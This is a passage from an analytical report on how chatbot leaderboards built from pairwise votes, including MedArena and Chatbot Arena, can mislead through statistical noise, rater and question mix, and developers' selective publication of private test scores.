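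Checking a ranking repeatedly adds further false alarms. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined the ranking 200 times as results arrived. Methods designed to limit false statements to 5% of evaluations made at least one in 30% to 51% of them. A live leaderboard makes such checking likely, particularly if a company announces a result on the day its model reaches first place. Khosravi and Huo's solution requires every model to answer the same questions and doesn't cover pairwise votes, but they describe a separate method that does.

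### The order of votes and the size of K

The margins so far assume that the ratings are fitted to all votes at once. Sequential Elo updates add a further error because they give recent votes more weight. If two models are equally good, each vote moves the gap between their ratings up or down by about K points, while the expected-score formula shrinks the gap by an average of about K/347 of its size per vote. These effects balance when the standard deviation of the gap is about √(174K) points, which is 26 points with K at 4 and 75 points with K at 32. More votes don't reduce this error, because the influence of old votes fades as new ones arrive.

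Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed in *Elo Uncovered* that chatbots' Elo ratings can depend on the order of the votes. They simulated 1,000 votes between two models, shuffled the votes into different orders, and recalculated the ratings with K between 1 and 64. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of votes. When it won 51%, a single order could leave the worse model ahead, especially with a large K. Ratings based on human votes were likewise stable for two models with a 64–36 split and volatile for two with a 51–49 split.

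Boubdir and colleagues recommended averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders of the votes. That removes most of the effect of order but adds no information about the models. A model that truly wins 51% of the time will still trail its opponent after 1,000 votes in about a quarter of samples. Averaging also doesn't correct a K that is too small. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With K at 1, the average over 100 orders wrongly put C ahead of B, 1361 to 1343, probably because C's rating had not yet fallen far enough to reflect B's losses to A. With K at 16, B was ahead by 8 points.

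Kovuru and Jannu avoid the problem by regularly refitting the ratings to all the votes and publishing the result as the official rating, with the sequential value beside it. Some sites still use sequential updates alone, such as *SlopBench* (2026), where visitors pick the sloppier of two texts. It uses a K of 32 for 18 models with 142 to 181 recorded comparisons each. Gaps of a few dozen points on such a board are well within the fluctuation that K alone produces.

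### Sensitivity to a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Trying every subset would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to confirm the change. On a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both of those votes, the same version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

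Upsets pull hardest on the ratings in a Bradley–Terry fit, as they do in Elo updates. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, one loss pulls its rating down 19 times as hard as one win pulls it up. A physician who clicks the wrong button would therefore distort the ratings more when comparing the best chatbot with the worst than when comparing two closely rated ones.

Huang and colleagues also repeated the test with ranks based on bootstrap intervals. This time they counted a change if any model joined or left the group sharing first place.

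| Votes by people | Total votes | Removed to change the top rating | Removed to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

These are worst cases. When the team removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and on the other datasets it never changed. The two-vote result mainly reflects a near tie between the two GPT-4 versions. MT-bench was more robust, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions may explain this. That would be encouraging for physician panels, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and wide gaps between them would also make the ranking robust.

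Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the test in May 2026. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they found that reversing three votes or removing five changed the leader. Across seven datasets, including two from sport, moving one model above another with no overlap between their intervals took on average about 13 times as many changes as swapping their order, so intervals give partial protection. When they removed one influential model and its 6.2% of the votes from the Chatbot Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Withdrawing an old chatbot from a leaderboard can therefore reorder those that remain.

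### When preferences are not transitive

Preferences are transitive if, whenever physicians prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes. If the site collects 300 votes on A against B and 100 on each of the other pairs, A leads B by 40 points, with C halfway between them. If the 300 votes are on B against C, B comes first and C last. The leader therefore depends on which pair the site showed most often, even though physicians' preferences are the same in both cases. Weighting the pairs equally, as Chatbot Arena does, gives all three the same rating.

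Ratings can mislead even when preferences are not circular. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which model A beats each of its rivals, B and C, 60% of the time but ranks second because B beats C 88% of the time. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted ratings rank models by total wins. With 100 votes per pair, A has 120 wins and B has 128, so B is rated about 20 points above A. In medicine, this could happen if C made errors that were obvious beside B's answers but hard to notice beside A's.

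The percentages in that example violate a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If A is preferred to B and B to C, then A should be preferred to C at least as often as the higher of those two percentages, here 88%. Every Bradley–Terry model satisfies this rule. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested it on choices made by language models and found more violations than chance could explain in every combination of model and dataset.

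Analysts can test the fit with log odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds around any circle of models must add up to zero, because the differences in strength cancel out. In the 60% circle, each pair contributes ln(60/40), or 0.41, and the total is 1.22. With 100 votes on each pair, the standard error of the total is 0.35, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With ten votes on each pair, the standard error is 1.12, and the circle can't be distinguished from noise. A small physician study can therefore pass the test even when its preferences are circular, because it has too few votes to detect the circle.

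To check how well ratings fit a whole leaderboard, an analyst can fit them, simulate many sets of votes from them, and see whether the real votes fit worse than the simulated ones. Xing did this with the Chatbot Arena data that Huang and colleagues used, keeping 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. Circular patterns, which no set of ratings can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the misfit was small, and the evidence for it was weaker when ties were counted as half-wins (p = 0.06).

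Pooled preferences can form a circle even when every physician is consistent. Suppose one physician ranks three chatbots in the order A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Xing notes that pooling votes over different people and prompts could have produced the circular patterns in the Chatbot Arena data. An analyst who suspects this can fit separate ratings for each group of physicians or type of question, but every rating will then have a wider margin.

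## Why the choice of raters and questions can reverse a ranking

Two chatbots can change places on a leaderboard when the mix of voters changes, even if no voter changes their mind. The overall chance that physicians prefer A to B is an average over groups of physicians, and each group counts in proportion to the votes it casts. If specialists cast a share s of the votes and generalists cast the rest, then

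P(A beats B) = s × (specialists' preference for A) + (1 − s) × (generalists' preference for A)

Suppose specialists prefer A 60% of the time and generalists prefer A 42% of the time.

| Specialists' share of votes | A's overall share of wins | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.0% | B leads by 56 points |
| 30% | 47.4% | B leads by 18 points |
| 44% | about 50% | level |
| 70% | 54.6% | A leads by 32 points |
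| 100% | 60.0% | A leads by 70 points |

A company that recruits its raters through family practices could honestly report that B is better, while one that recruits through a cardiology society reports the opposite. Collecting more votes would not resolve this disagreement. With 10,000 independent votes, 30% of them from specialists, B leads by 18 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Another 10,000 votes from the same mix would shrink the margin, but the estimate would stay near 18 points.

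The weights are shares of votes, which can differ from shares of physicians. If specialists are 30% of the physicians but each casts twice as many votes as a generalist, they supply 46% of the votes, and A leads by 2 points. A few physicians who vote often can therefore change the order, even if the same physicians are recruited.

### How much groups of raters differ

Among the general public, differences between groups of raters can change which chatbot comes first. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 chatbots on topics of their own choice. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among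 Britons aged 55 and over. Older people in both countries put Gemini 2.5 Pro first. Some of the differences in rank further down the list are probably noise, since many of the lower-ranked chatbots were too close to separate.

The evidence for doctors is weaker. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* covers the concluding summaries of radiology reports, known as impressions. In this study, the radiologists who had written the original reports preferred a custom AI model's impressions to a generic model's by 39.5 percentage points. Oncologists preferred them by only 2.1 points, a gap that chance could easily produce. The radiologists also favoured the original impressions over the custom model's by 9.0 points, while the oncologists favoured the custom model's by 5.4, but neither result was statistically significant. The size of a model's lead clearly depended on who was rating,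 but the evidence for a reversal is weak.

Sometimes very different raters agree. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, patients and physicians both ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first most often and Google Search last most often. If most raters in every group prefer A to B on the same questions, changing the groups' weights cannot put B ahead. The mix of raters matters when most raters in one group prefer A and most in another prefer B, which is likely to happen in close contests near the top of a leaderboard.

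### The mix of questions

The mix of questions can reverse a ranking in the same way. Suppose physicians prefer chatbot A's answers to chatbot B's 65% of the time on drug dosing and 40% of the time on letters to patients. If 60% of the questions are about dosing and the rest are letters, A leads by 35 Elo points, but if only 20% are about dosing, B leads by 35.

Physicians seem to look for different things in different tasks. Wu and colleagues sorted 153 written reasons that clinicians on MedArena gave for their votes. Depth and detail accounted for 75% of the reasons given on documentation and practical questions, while presentation and clarity accounted for 60% of those given on communication with patients. The percentages are rough because there were so few comments, but a chatbot that writes long, thorough answers would probably do better on a site where most requests are for documentation.

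When physicians ask their own questions, the effect of the raters is hard to separate from the effect of the questions. Cardiologists ask about stents and family doctors ask about coughs, so a difference between their votes may come from the doctors' tastes or from the chatbots' knowledge of each subject. To find out which, both groups would have to judge answers to the same questions. Few platforms have a balanced mix of specialties. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, for example, urology supplied 556 comparisons, more than internal medicine did. Different raters and questions may also be one reason why two blinded physician studies reached opposite results on OpenEvidence.

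### When models answer different questions

A worse problem arises when the chatbots on a leaderboard have not faced the same questions. In this example, A does better than B against a third chatbot, C, on both kinds of question:

| Question type | A's wins against C | B's wins against C |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosing | 60% | 50% |
| Patient letters | 75% | 64% |

Suppose physicians compare A with C only on dosing, and B with C only on letters. They prefer A to C 60% of the time, which puts A 70 points above C, and B to C 64% of the time, which puts B 100 points above C. The leaderboard then ranks B 30 points above A, although A is better at both tasks, because B was compared with C on the questions C handles badly.

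A ranking can reverse when a site retires a model while its users' questions are changing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation with four models whose strengths differed across two tasks. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first task but a 20% chance on the second. The first 1,000 comparisons came mostly from the first task and the next 1,000 mostly from the second. When D was retired halfway through, A and D ranked lower, and B and C higher, than when all four models stayed in. Since the researchers chose the win rates, the simulation shows that such a reversal is possible but not how common it is. Users' questions did change on Chatbot Arena, where the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025.

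Giving every chatbot the same questions avoids the problem. A live site can't easily do that, but it can fit ratings to votes from a period when all the models were available, or compare models within one type of question.

### Reporting by group

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate rating for each group of raters or type of question, so that a neurologist can look up the neurology ranking. These ratings are less precise because each uses fewer comparisons. Wu and colleagues list the chatbot with the highest win rate in each medical field. In neurology it is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 8 of 13 comparisons, giving a 95% interval of about 36% to 82%. Its win rate is probably also an overestimate, because picking the best of several chatbots favours whichever was luckiest. The largest field, general internal medicine, has 132 comparisons for its top model.

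Small groups can make disagreement look greater than it is. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate ratings to groups of Chatbot Arena votes, divided by language and task. Grok-4 ranked in the top five of 52 chatbots overall but last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. However, the team accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, which is too few to link all 52 chatbots because that takes comparisons on at least 51 pairs. They also tested each group's ratings on the votes used to fit them, so a small group's ratings could look more accurate than they were by matching noise in its votes.

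Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. But a vote counts as covered if any one of the five predicts it with enough confidence. This test is easy to pass, since even a ranking and its exact reverse would together pick the winner of every vote.

The case for several rankings doesn't depend on those figures. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that when tastes conflict strongly, a leaderboard may have no single quality score to estimate, and proposes leaderboards that represent the different tastes fairly. In the example of specialists and generalists, A's 70-point lead and B's 56-point lead are both correct, and averaging them hides each group's own result, which a physician in that group would want to know.

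### Reweighting to a stated population

Reweighting keeps a single ranking but makes its mix of voters explicit. The analyst chooses a target mix, such as half specialists and half generalists for a particular hospital, and weights the votes to match. If specialists cast 30% of the votes, each of their votes counts as 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each generalist's vote counts as 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. In the example, A's share becomes 51% and A leads by 7 Elo points.

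Giving some votes much more weight than others makes the estimated rating gap less precise. If specialists cast 30% of 1,000 votes, the reweighted votes are about as precise as 840 unweighted ones. If they cast only 5%, each of their 50 votes must count as ten, and the full set is about as precise as 190 unweighted votes. The margin of error on the gap is then about 49 points, compared with about 22 without reweighting.

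Petrova and colleagues deal with small groups by estimating all of them together. Their model gives each chatbot a baseline strength and adds an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. It pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the votes support them, so a few odd votes in a small group have little effect. They then average the adjustments using each group's share of the census population:

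population strength = baseline strength + scaled sum of the census-weighted adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics

A medical platform could do the same with specialty, country and years in practice, using a register of physicians in place of a census. Adding the adjustments separately assumes that the effect of being a surgeon is the same in every country, which may not be true. Reweighting also can't supply the views of a group that never voted, and it assumes that the specialists who voted resemble those who didn't. Volunteers on a chatbot website may be unusually keen on chatbots, and weighting by specialty doesn't correct for that.

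The choice of target remains a judgement. A rating weighted to all physicians in a country could still mislead a children's hospital.

### Ratings for one user or one question

Reporting by group can go as far as a separate ranking for each physician, which MedArena offers after 20 votes. With 12 closely matched chatbots and 20 votes spread evenly over the pairs, the margin of error on the rating gap between any two chatbots is roughly 500 points, so the order is almost entirely luck.

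Noise may also explain why Gârbacea and colleagues' personal rankings of chatbots agreed so little with the overall ranking. One test would be to split each user's votes in half and check whether the halves agree better with each other than with the overall ranking. The team instead tried to predict personal ratings from the topics and writing style of each user's questions. Compared with predicting the average ratings for everyone, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, which suggests some real differences between users. However, the test covered only 18 users, and the team chose its model designs by their performance on those same users, so the gains are probably overstated.

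Rating chatbots for each question has better support. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained language models on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to read a question and output a Bradley–Terry strength for each of 130 chatbots. To rank chatbots for a hospital, an analyst would feed in a sample of the hospital's questions and average the predictions:

P(A beats B) = average over the questions of the logistic function of (θA − θB for that question)

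This is the weighted average from the start of the section, with each question as its own group. The average no longer follows a Bradley–Terry curve exactly, so Frick and colleagues fit one more set of strengths to it.

The method saves many votes. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for a single category needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Questions about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's traffic, so collecting enough SQL votes would take around a million votes in total. By contrast, the averaged predictions for Chinese and for mathematics came close to the vote-based rankings with only 100 to 250 questions and no new votes.

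Frick and colleagues also tested the predictions on 41,507 comparisons kept out of training. The predictions improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times as much as that leaderboard improved on a coin toss. The researchers then built a router, which sends each question to the chatbot with the highest predicted rating, and entered it on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. The best version scored 1389, against 1364 for the strongest single chatbot available to it. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of votes, so choosing a chatbot for each question helped modestly.

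These predictions describe what Chatbot Arena's voters would prefer, which makes them less useful to a hospital. Even when the questions are medical, the raters are still the public. Predicting physicians' choices would require training on physicians' votes, and MedArena had collected 1,571 by November 2025, about a thousandth as many as the existing predictions were trained on.

### When raters' standards rise

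The raters can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. To separate changes in the voters from changes in the chatbots, it compared votes on the same pair of chatbots at different times. It used only the 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 on, in which both chatbots were fixed versions.

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

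Changes in who voted explain only part of this. Voters the researchers followed for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and later arrivals were harsher from their first recorded vote. The rise persisted after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions. They could not compare votes on identical questions because the data contained no text, and they identified voters by network address, which several people may share. Still, rising standards are the most plausible explanation, since people were using better chatbots every few months.

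Preferences between the two answers were steadier. The stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes fell during 2023, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 percentage points a month, standard error 0.13). Rising standards therefore need not change the order of a leaderboard, but they can change the gaps if the analyst counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger chatbot wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and the decisive share falls from 70% to 56% as more voters reject both answers. Its Elo lead falls from 83 points to 66 if the analyst counts each of the remaining votes as half a win for each side, but stays at 120 if the analyst drops them.

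Approval rates are hard to compare across months because physicians' standards can change. If "neither" votes for a hospital's chatbot rose from 15% to 23% in a year, the hospital might conclude that the company had made the chatbot worse, even if the physicians had only come to expect more. Frick and colleagues use "both are bad" votes to give their ratings a fixed zero, so that a high rating means the answers are good and not just better than a rival's. But that zero would shift as physicians' standards rose.

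Keeping some unchanged chatbots in the comparisons makes it possible to correct for voters' rising standards. For each of 18 unchanged chatbots, the researchers estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the chatbot's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. These voters were members of the public, and physicians' standards may rise faster or more slowly, so a medical platform would need its own reference chatbots.

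## A live platform where clinicians vote on their own questions

MedArena's users write the questions they vote on, so its ratings depend on both who logs in and what they ask. Wu and colleagues admit only clinicians. Users can sign in through Doximity, a professional network that over 80% of US doctors have joined and that ties each account to a licensed clinician, or enter a National Provider Identifier, the number that licensed US healthcare providers hold, which the site looks up. Clinicians from other countries submit evidence such as a national ID or an institutional email address, but nobody verifies it. This gap is sizeable. *MedArena.ai* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2025), the slides of a talk given that March, reports that a third of the first 290 users came from outside the United States.

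The clinician then types a question, leaving out anything that identifies a patient, because the models' public interfaces don't comply with US medical privacy law. The site picks two models at random, and the four voting buttons appear once both answers are complete. About a fifth of users' conversations have several turns before the vote. One vote then covers the whole conversation, even when its turns are about separate questions. After voting, the clinician can send the same question to two more models, so one question can produce several votes.

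Wu and colleagues calculate Elo ratings, which start at 1000 for every model, and Bradley–Terry ratings with 95% bootstrap intervals. They don't mention grouping votes by clinician when they resample. Most users voted only a few times while a small group voted often, so the intervals are probably too narrow. They also don't explain how they count ties and votes for neither model in the ratings.

### The leaderboard of November 2025

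Between early March and November 1, 2025, 357 users cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. More than 84% of those who gave a profession were physicians, and 62% had at least five years of licensed experience. They came from 106 subspecialties, and internal medicine was the most common at 13%.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the clinicians' questions by type. About a third asked for medical facts or evidence, such as whether doctors routinely place stents inside the skull to treat stroke. Another third concerned treatment and guidelines, and about a fifth were cases to diagnose. The rest included requests for patient explanations, note templates and billing advice. Some prompts were not clinical questions. One user typed only "Hello", and another asked whether to blend broccoli for a newborn, which looks like a test of whether the chatbots would advise against it.

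Clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds judging each pair of answers, and an average of 2.5 minutes. The median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others. Two such answers come to about 1,300 words, or about five minutes' reading at an ordinary pace, so most clinicians can't have read both in full. They may not have needed to, since a cardiologist who knows how long a drug course should last can look straight for that figure. But in 55 seconds, a clinician could easily miss a wrong dose near the end of an otherwise good answer.

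The main table in the paper covers ten models:

| Model | Bradley–Terry rating | 95% interval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1128 | 1093 to 1173 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 1103 | 1074 to 1138 | 53% |
| Perplexity Sonar (Llama 3.1) | 1021 | 983 to 1064 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1007 | 959 to 1056 | 41% |
| o3-mini | 992 | 955 to 1040 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 939 to 1041 | 38% |
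| o1 | 981 | 934 to 1033 | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 952 | 899 to 1008 | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 812 to 921 | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 792 | 541 to 943 | 20% |

The ratings don't reliably separate all ten models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and GPT-4o are clearly ahead of the rest, but the difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.149). The ratings of the next six models all overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is below most of those six, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had so few votes that it could be level with some of them or far behind. GPT-4o's lead over Perplexity's model was the only statistically significant gap between adjacent models (p = 0.047).

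The site collected an average of about 24 votes for each of the 66 pairs of models. Even if all 24 were decisive, the margin of error on a direct comparison would be about 139 Elo points. The published intervals are much narrower because the Bradley–Terry fit also uses votes from other pairs. Still, 24 votes per pair are too few for a serious test of whether one number per model describes clinicians' preferences.

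Some of the paper's figures conflict. The top model's Bradley–Terry rating is 1110 in the text, 1128 in the main table and 1139 in a supplementary table. The ten ratings average 983 in the main table and 1000 in the supplementary one, and adding 17 points to each rating in the main table brings every model within 11 points of its supplementary rating. Most of the disagreement between the tables therefore comes from different zero points, perhaps because one fit included all 12 models and the other only ten. This doesn't explain the figure of 1110, or why Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Elo rating is 848 in the text and 902 in the table.

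Wu and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Pro second in the text but omit it from both tables, apparently because it was one of two models with too few votes. Yet they keep Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose interval is 402 points wide. Anyone who reads only the abstract will think Google's models took the top two places, but the table lists GPT-4o second. Gemini 1.5 Flash also shows how slowly Elo ratings move with a K of 4. In the supplementary table, its Bradley–Terry rating is 810, but its Elo rating is 979, still close to the starting value.

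In some other fields, as in neurology, Wu and colleagues name a winner based on few votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking leads in cardiology with 20 wins in 27 comparisons, which gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 87%. In infectious diseases it won 20 of 30 (49% to 81%). GPT-4o leads in imaging with 16 wins in 24 (47% to 82%). Across the four groups of questions where Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first, it won 66% of comparisons, which is well inside its interval for cardiology. The votes are therefore not evidence that the model is better at cardiology than at anything else.

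Even so, Angela Zhang, one of the MedArena researchers, wrote in *Why We Need Platforms to Evaluate LLMs*, an Op-Med essay for Doximity's members, that the Gemini model gave the "most accurate" summaries for cardiology questions and that GPT-4o excelled at neuroanatomy. But the votes measure preference, not accuracy, and the paper's top model in neurology is Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on 13 comparisons.

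### Formatting and the reasons clinicians gave

Wu and colleagues also fitted a style-controlled rating, with terms for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. Its correlation with the plain rating was 0.96, and they conclude that style doesn't significantly affect the rankings. However, a correlation across all the models mostly reflects the large gaps between the best and the worst, and the order at the top did change: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first. In the supplementary table, which omits Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46 points and GPT-4o lost 9, so GPT-4o moved ahead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points.

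Bold text had the largest coefficient, 0.631, with an interval from 0.297 to 1.008. One standardised unit of extra bold text is equivalent to 110 rating points, slightly more than the gap between first and third place in the main table. Lists had a coefficient of −0.399, equivalent to about 69 points against the answer with more of them. Answers with many lists often contain a lot of bold text too, so the two effects are hard to separate and both figures are approximate.

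The evidence on answer length was less clear. In a simple comparison, preferred answers were longer (p < 0.0001), but this may be because popular models write more. In the rating model, the coefficient for length was 0.118, with an interval from −0.073 to 0.322. That interval includes zero, but it also includes 0.249, the coefficient LMSYS found for Chatbot Arena's voters on a similar scale. Clinicians may therefore like long answers as much as the public does, and 1,571 votes were too few to conclude that length has no meaningful effect.

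Clinicians explained 153 of their votes, or 9.7%. About a third of these explanations concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy and clinical validity, and about a tenth references and up-to-date guidelines. According to the abstract, clinicians cited depth and clarity more often than factual accuracy. This is true of the two combined, but they cited clarity alone less often than accuracy.

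The sorting of the comments may also be unreliable, because GPT-4o-mini did it. An earlier classification, shown in Wu and colleagues' March 2025 slides, put one comment under depth and specificity even though it read "Both are wrong" and explained that the chatbots had misidentified a structure in a microscope image. If the later classification contains similar mistakes, the reported share of comments about accuracy is too low. Clinicians also can't cite errors they overlook, so the comments can't show how much accuracy would matter to someone who had checked both answers.

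### Ratings that arrive too late

By April 23, 2025, about seven weeks after the launch, Wu and colleagues had collected over 1,200 votes from more than 300 clinicians. They collected at most 370 more over the next six months. The weekly pace fell from roughly 170 votes to 14, and about three-quarters of the votes used for the November leaderboard date from that spring.

The top three models in April were Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in that order, and the November text lists the same three with second and third swapped. The April announcement also described Google's Gemini models as significantly preferred to GPT-4o, but the November table doesn't support this. In that table, GPT-4o is statistically tied with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 96 points above the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

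A slow flow of votes makes it hard to rate new models while they are still new. The 1,571 votes gave each model about 260 comparisons on average. At 14 votes a week, a new model would need more than four months to collect that many even if it appeared in every comparison, and more than two years if the site chose models evenly.

AI companies release models faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by the time the MedArena paper appeared in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had been on general leaderboards for months. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, had 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1527, and both it and the models just behind it were generations newer than any in MedArena's table. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models on several days of one week in October.

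MedArena may still be collecting votes. An undated page from Stanford's Department of Biomedical Data Science (DBDS) invites clinicians to log in and compare frontier models. But MedArena's published ratings can't help a hospital choose between the chatbots on sale in late 2026. They are more useful as evidence of what clinicians ask and what they like in an answer, which probably changes more slowly than the models.

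### Whether lay voters would give the same order

Open arenas collect votes quickly because anyone can take part. If their medical rankings matched clinicians' rankings, there would be little need for a slower site restricted to clinicians. The available comparisons are indirect, because none of them had both groups judge the same answers.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, ranked 71 models by their results on 1,100 medical exam questions and compared that ranking with several leaderboards. They used Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.568 for the 36 models that also appeared in LMArena's medical category, so the two rankings agreed on about 78% of pairs. For the 21 models in a version limited to expert voters, tau was 0.438, which means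 agreement on about 72% of pairs. Adjusting the exam results for question difficulty raised the tau values slightly, to 0.594 and 0.476.

These figures don't show that experts' preferences are further from exam results than lay preferences are. The 21 models were a different set from the 36, and if they were closer to each other in quality, any two rankings of them would agree less. The figures also don't measure how well lay and expert voters agree with each other. The expert label is less reliable than MedArena's, because Luo and colleagues selected the votes by an occupational tag and the open site doesn't require users to log in or prove a profession. They could compare exam results with MedArena's own ranking for only three models. The order was the same in both, which would happen by chance one time in six.

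LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* shows how much ratings can differ between general and expert use. It compares December 2025 ratings for all prompts with ratings for only the hardest prompts from expert users, across all fields, not just medicine. On all prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were almost level, at 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 led by 1545 to 1440, so it would be expected to win about 65% of votes between the two. Either the different voters or the different questions could explain the change.

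An expert leaderboard covering all fields may be a poor guide to clinicians' preferences. On LMArena, versions of GPT-4o rated 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than overall, while OpenAI's o3 and o4 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rated higher. On MedArena, GPT-4o was more than 110 points ahead of both o1 and o3-mini, two earlier OpenAI reasoning models. The comparison is loose because the model versions differ and LMArena's figures include style control. The clinicians' favourite, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, is also a reasoning model, so they weren't simply averse to reasoning models.

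Part of any difference may come from the questions. The data company Scale, which runs its own arena, found that healthcare professionals and the general public ask chatbots clearly different questions about health. The mix of questions in an open site's medical category therefore depends on whether its users are mostly patients or doctors. BiomedArena, which LMArena announced as a partnership with a biomedical data company, concentrates on laboratory and research work, so it doesn't replace a platform built on clinicians' questions.

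### Private testing by developers

Open arenas can also let developers choose which scores to publish, a weakness that MedArena's design avoids. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chatbot Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and then publish only one version's score. Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, ahead of its Llama 4 release. According to the paper's later conference version, the developer that tested 27 versions then made one model public, in second place. Eight of the paper's 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena.

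Selective publication raises scores even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually partly due to good luck. To show this, the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

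LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap, so chance could explain the difference in their scores. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher score, 1069, still gains 17 points by chance.

The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation in which testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, though another passage gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena replied that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated versions vary in quality, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Chance alone would produce a similar gain, because the standard error of a rating with 3,000 votes is about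 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high.

A larger gain requires versions that really differ in how much voters like them. The published score may then be accurate, but it describes the version best suited to the arena's voters, and developers can aim for that. In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick that would rank near the top. Meta released a version without this tuning, and it ranked lower.

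Developers also receive users' prompts when their models take part, which they can use for tuning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. In an experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show the same gain with human voters. LMArena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and gave its own as 40.9%. The difference was mostly due to definitions, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* had counted fully open-source models separately from those with only their weights published, and its figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

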